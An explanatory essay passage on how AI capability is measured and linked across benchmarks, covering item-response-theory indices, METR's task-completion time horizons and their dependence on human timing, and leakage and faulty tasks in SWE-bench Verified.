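Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with the two-parameter formula, treating each whole benchmark as one question:

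$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. A single least-squares fit estimates all these values from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and models that took several tests link the benchmarks. Setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1 fixes the zero and the unit of the scale.

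On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 one of 2.65. The formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93% for them. That is a small difference for two and a half years of progress, which is why the harder benchmarks are needed. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They also estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given capability fell about sixfold a year, but the plausible range runs from no fall to fiftyfold.

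This scale includes no people, and adding them would be harder than adding another model. If ordinary people scored 94% on a benchmark like WinoGrande and 0% on research mathematics, the first score would imply a capability of 2.75, above GPT-5's, and the second would imply one far below it. No single scale fits both people and models, because questions that are easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. Ho and colleagues found a mild form of this mismatch among models. Anthropic's models do better on coding than the formula predicts and worse on a test with images.

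The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It likens the index to an IQ test, but the two are alike only in method, because an index value of 100 doesn't represent the average person as an IQ of 100 does. Epoch AI also refits the whole model whenever new results arrive, so an old AI model's value can change slightly even if that model hasn't been retested. A chart of the index, like a chart of Edwards's historical chess ratings, should therefore give the date of the version it uses.

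Researchers also use such indices to look for acceleration, which requires a unit to mean the same everywhere on the scale. Ho and colleagues find that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. However, their detector also found acceleration an average of 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. They suspect that the fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet. If so, the index overrates the latest models that score well on them, and steady progress can look like acceleration.

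The same caution applies to a more recent figure, a 1.9-fold acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress since October 2025. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR measured the change on Anthropic's own capability index and considered its cause uncertain. Outsiders can check little of the wider assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

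### Forecasting questions as the link

Forecasting benchmarks rate people and AI systems on the same scale. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty and places superforecasters on its scale using the questions that both they and AI systems answered in 2024. Systems that forecast in several rounds link later rounds to that scale.

Linking through one AI system can make new questions look harder than they are if the system's knowledge is out of date. Suppose that in 2024 superforecasters have an average error of 0.10 and an AI system has 0.15 on the same questions. In 2026 the unchanged system has an error of 0.20 on new questions. The method therefore counts the new questions as 0.05 harder and adjusts a new system's error from 0.12 to 0.07, which beats the superforecasters. But if the old system did worse only because its knowledge was two years out of date, the questions were no harder,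 and the new system's error should stay at 0.12, which is worse than the superforecasters' 0.10. Linking through many systems with access to current news reduces this problem, and having superforecasters answer the new questions avoids it.

### Human working time as the unit

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's working time, which is usually much shorter.

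Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show that this is item response theory with an outside anchor. METR's formula for the chance $p$ that a model solves a task that takes people $t$ minutes is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes. A model with $\alpha = 6$ and $\beta = 1$ has a horizon of 64 minutes. It should solve 73% of 32-minute tasks and 27% of 128-minute tasks. In an ordinary exam the difficulty of a question comes from the candidates' answers, whereas here it comes from a stopwatch.

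METR hires software, machine learning and cybersecurity professionals with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The suite's 228 tasks typically have about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's estimate. The hired professionals start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers.

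If people become twice as fast at every task, all the times halve and so do all the horizons. GPT-5's would drop to about 69 minutes with no change in the model. What this does to the trend depends on when METR times the tasks:

- If it keeps the old times, the curve doesn't move, and its unit remains the working minute of the engineers it originally hired.
- If it times every task again and recalculates every model, the whole curve drops by half but the doubling time stays the same.
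- If it times only new tasks, the curve has a false bend where they enter.

A steady change in human speed would also alter the slope. Suppose horizons double every four months, an eightfold rise in a year, while people get twice as fast every year. If METR measured every new model against that year's people, horizons would rise only fourfold a year, doubling every six months.

AI tools are the most likely reason for people to get faster, and they wouldn't speed up all tasks equally. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates time horizons from a different set of machine learning tasks, notes that METR let people use language models on one group of its tasks, which lowers the measured horizons. In the extreme case, a person with the best model needs only ten minutes to request and check a solution to any task the model can solve. Every solved task would count as a ten-minute task, and the horizon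 would stop growing even if the models kept improving.

The existing times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, which puts GPT-5's anywhere from one hour to just over five. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all times by the same factor only shifts the curve. The doubling time could change more if METR's strongest people had mostly done its hardest tasks, but ErnestScribbler had no data to test this.

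Other definitions of a horizon are far more sensitive to assumptions. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines it as the task length at which a model becomes less reliable than people. Human success also falls as tasks get longer, so the two success curves can run almost parallel and cross only at extremely long task lengths, or hardly ever. The figure in the title is one estimate for Claude Opus 4.5. The estimate drops to 35.9 minutes if well-paid people would do about twice as well as METR's participants on the longest tasks. That assumption moves the estimated date of human-level reliability much less, from early to late 2026.

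Equal ratios of human time do not correspond to equal steps in difficulty for a model. Nguyen and Fithian fitted a flexible curve to the results of 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

The suite is running out of tasks hard enough for the strongest models, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an update with new tasks. METR estimates that some of these would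 take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The more a scale relies on estimated times, the less its unit reflects people's actual work.

### Tasks that leak or become too easy

A task whose wording stays the same can become much easier for a model if the answer is in its training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI released in 2024, became the standard coding test for new models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it.

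The problems come from public code that developers also use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a specific parameter that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from later release notes.

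Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Losing them would lower a model's score from 80.9% to 74.7%. On a scale like Ho and colleagues', with a slope of 1, that is a fall of 0.36 units, or about eight months of progress. Averaging dozens of benchmarks into an index dilutes the error from one of them, but only if the others don't have the same problem.

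Faulty tasks caused the opposite error. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82). Many had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 83.6%, so the best models were close to the highest score an honest solver could get. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%.

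Scores also depend on the equipment used for the tasks. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded the software models use to work on these problems and raised the token limits, and scores on the same tasks rose significantly. SSDF's new computers had the same effect on chess programs in 2008. Epoch AI re-ran key models and shows only the new results by default, so the upgrade doesn't look like a jump in model ability.

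Even a clean test measures ability less precisely once it is too easy. As *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, questions of similar difficulty measure precisely within a narrow range of ability, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range less precisely. For questions of equal difficulty, the error formula for linking rating pools also gives the standard error of a model's estimated capability, with 1 divided by the slope in place of 173.7. With 500 questions and a slope of 1, the error is 0.09 at a score of 50%, 0.21 at 95% and 0.45 at 99%. At Ho and colleagues' rate of progress, an error of 0.45 is equivalent to about ten months. Mistakes in the answer key are worse because adding questions doesn't reduce the error they cause. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect model scores about 95%.

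Keeping some tasks private helps against leaks. Replacing an easy test while some models still score in the middle range on both it and the new one keeps the link precise. The human baselines need the same maintenance. METR could have new people repeat 30 of its old tasks, as the SAT's researchers did with the 2005 form. If people's times for a task typically differ by a factor of about 2.3, comparing four new times with four old ones on each task would measure a general change in speed to within about 11%. It may be harder to find people willing to work without AI, since many developers in METR's recent study were unwilling.
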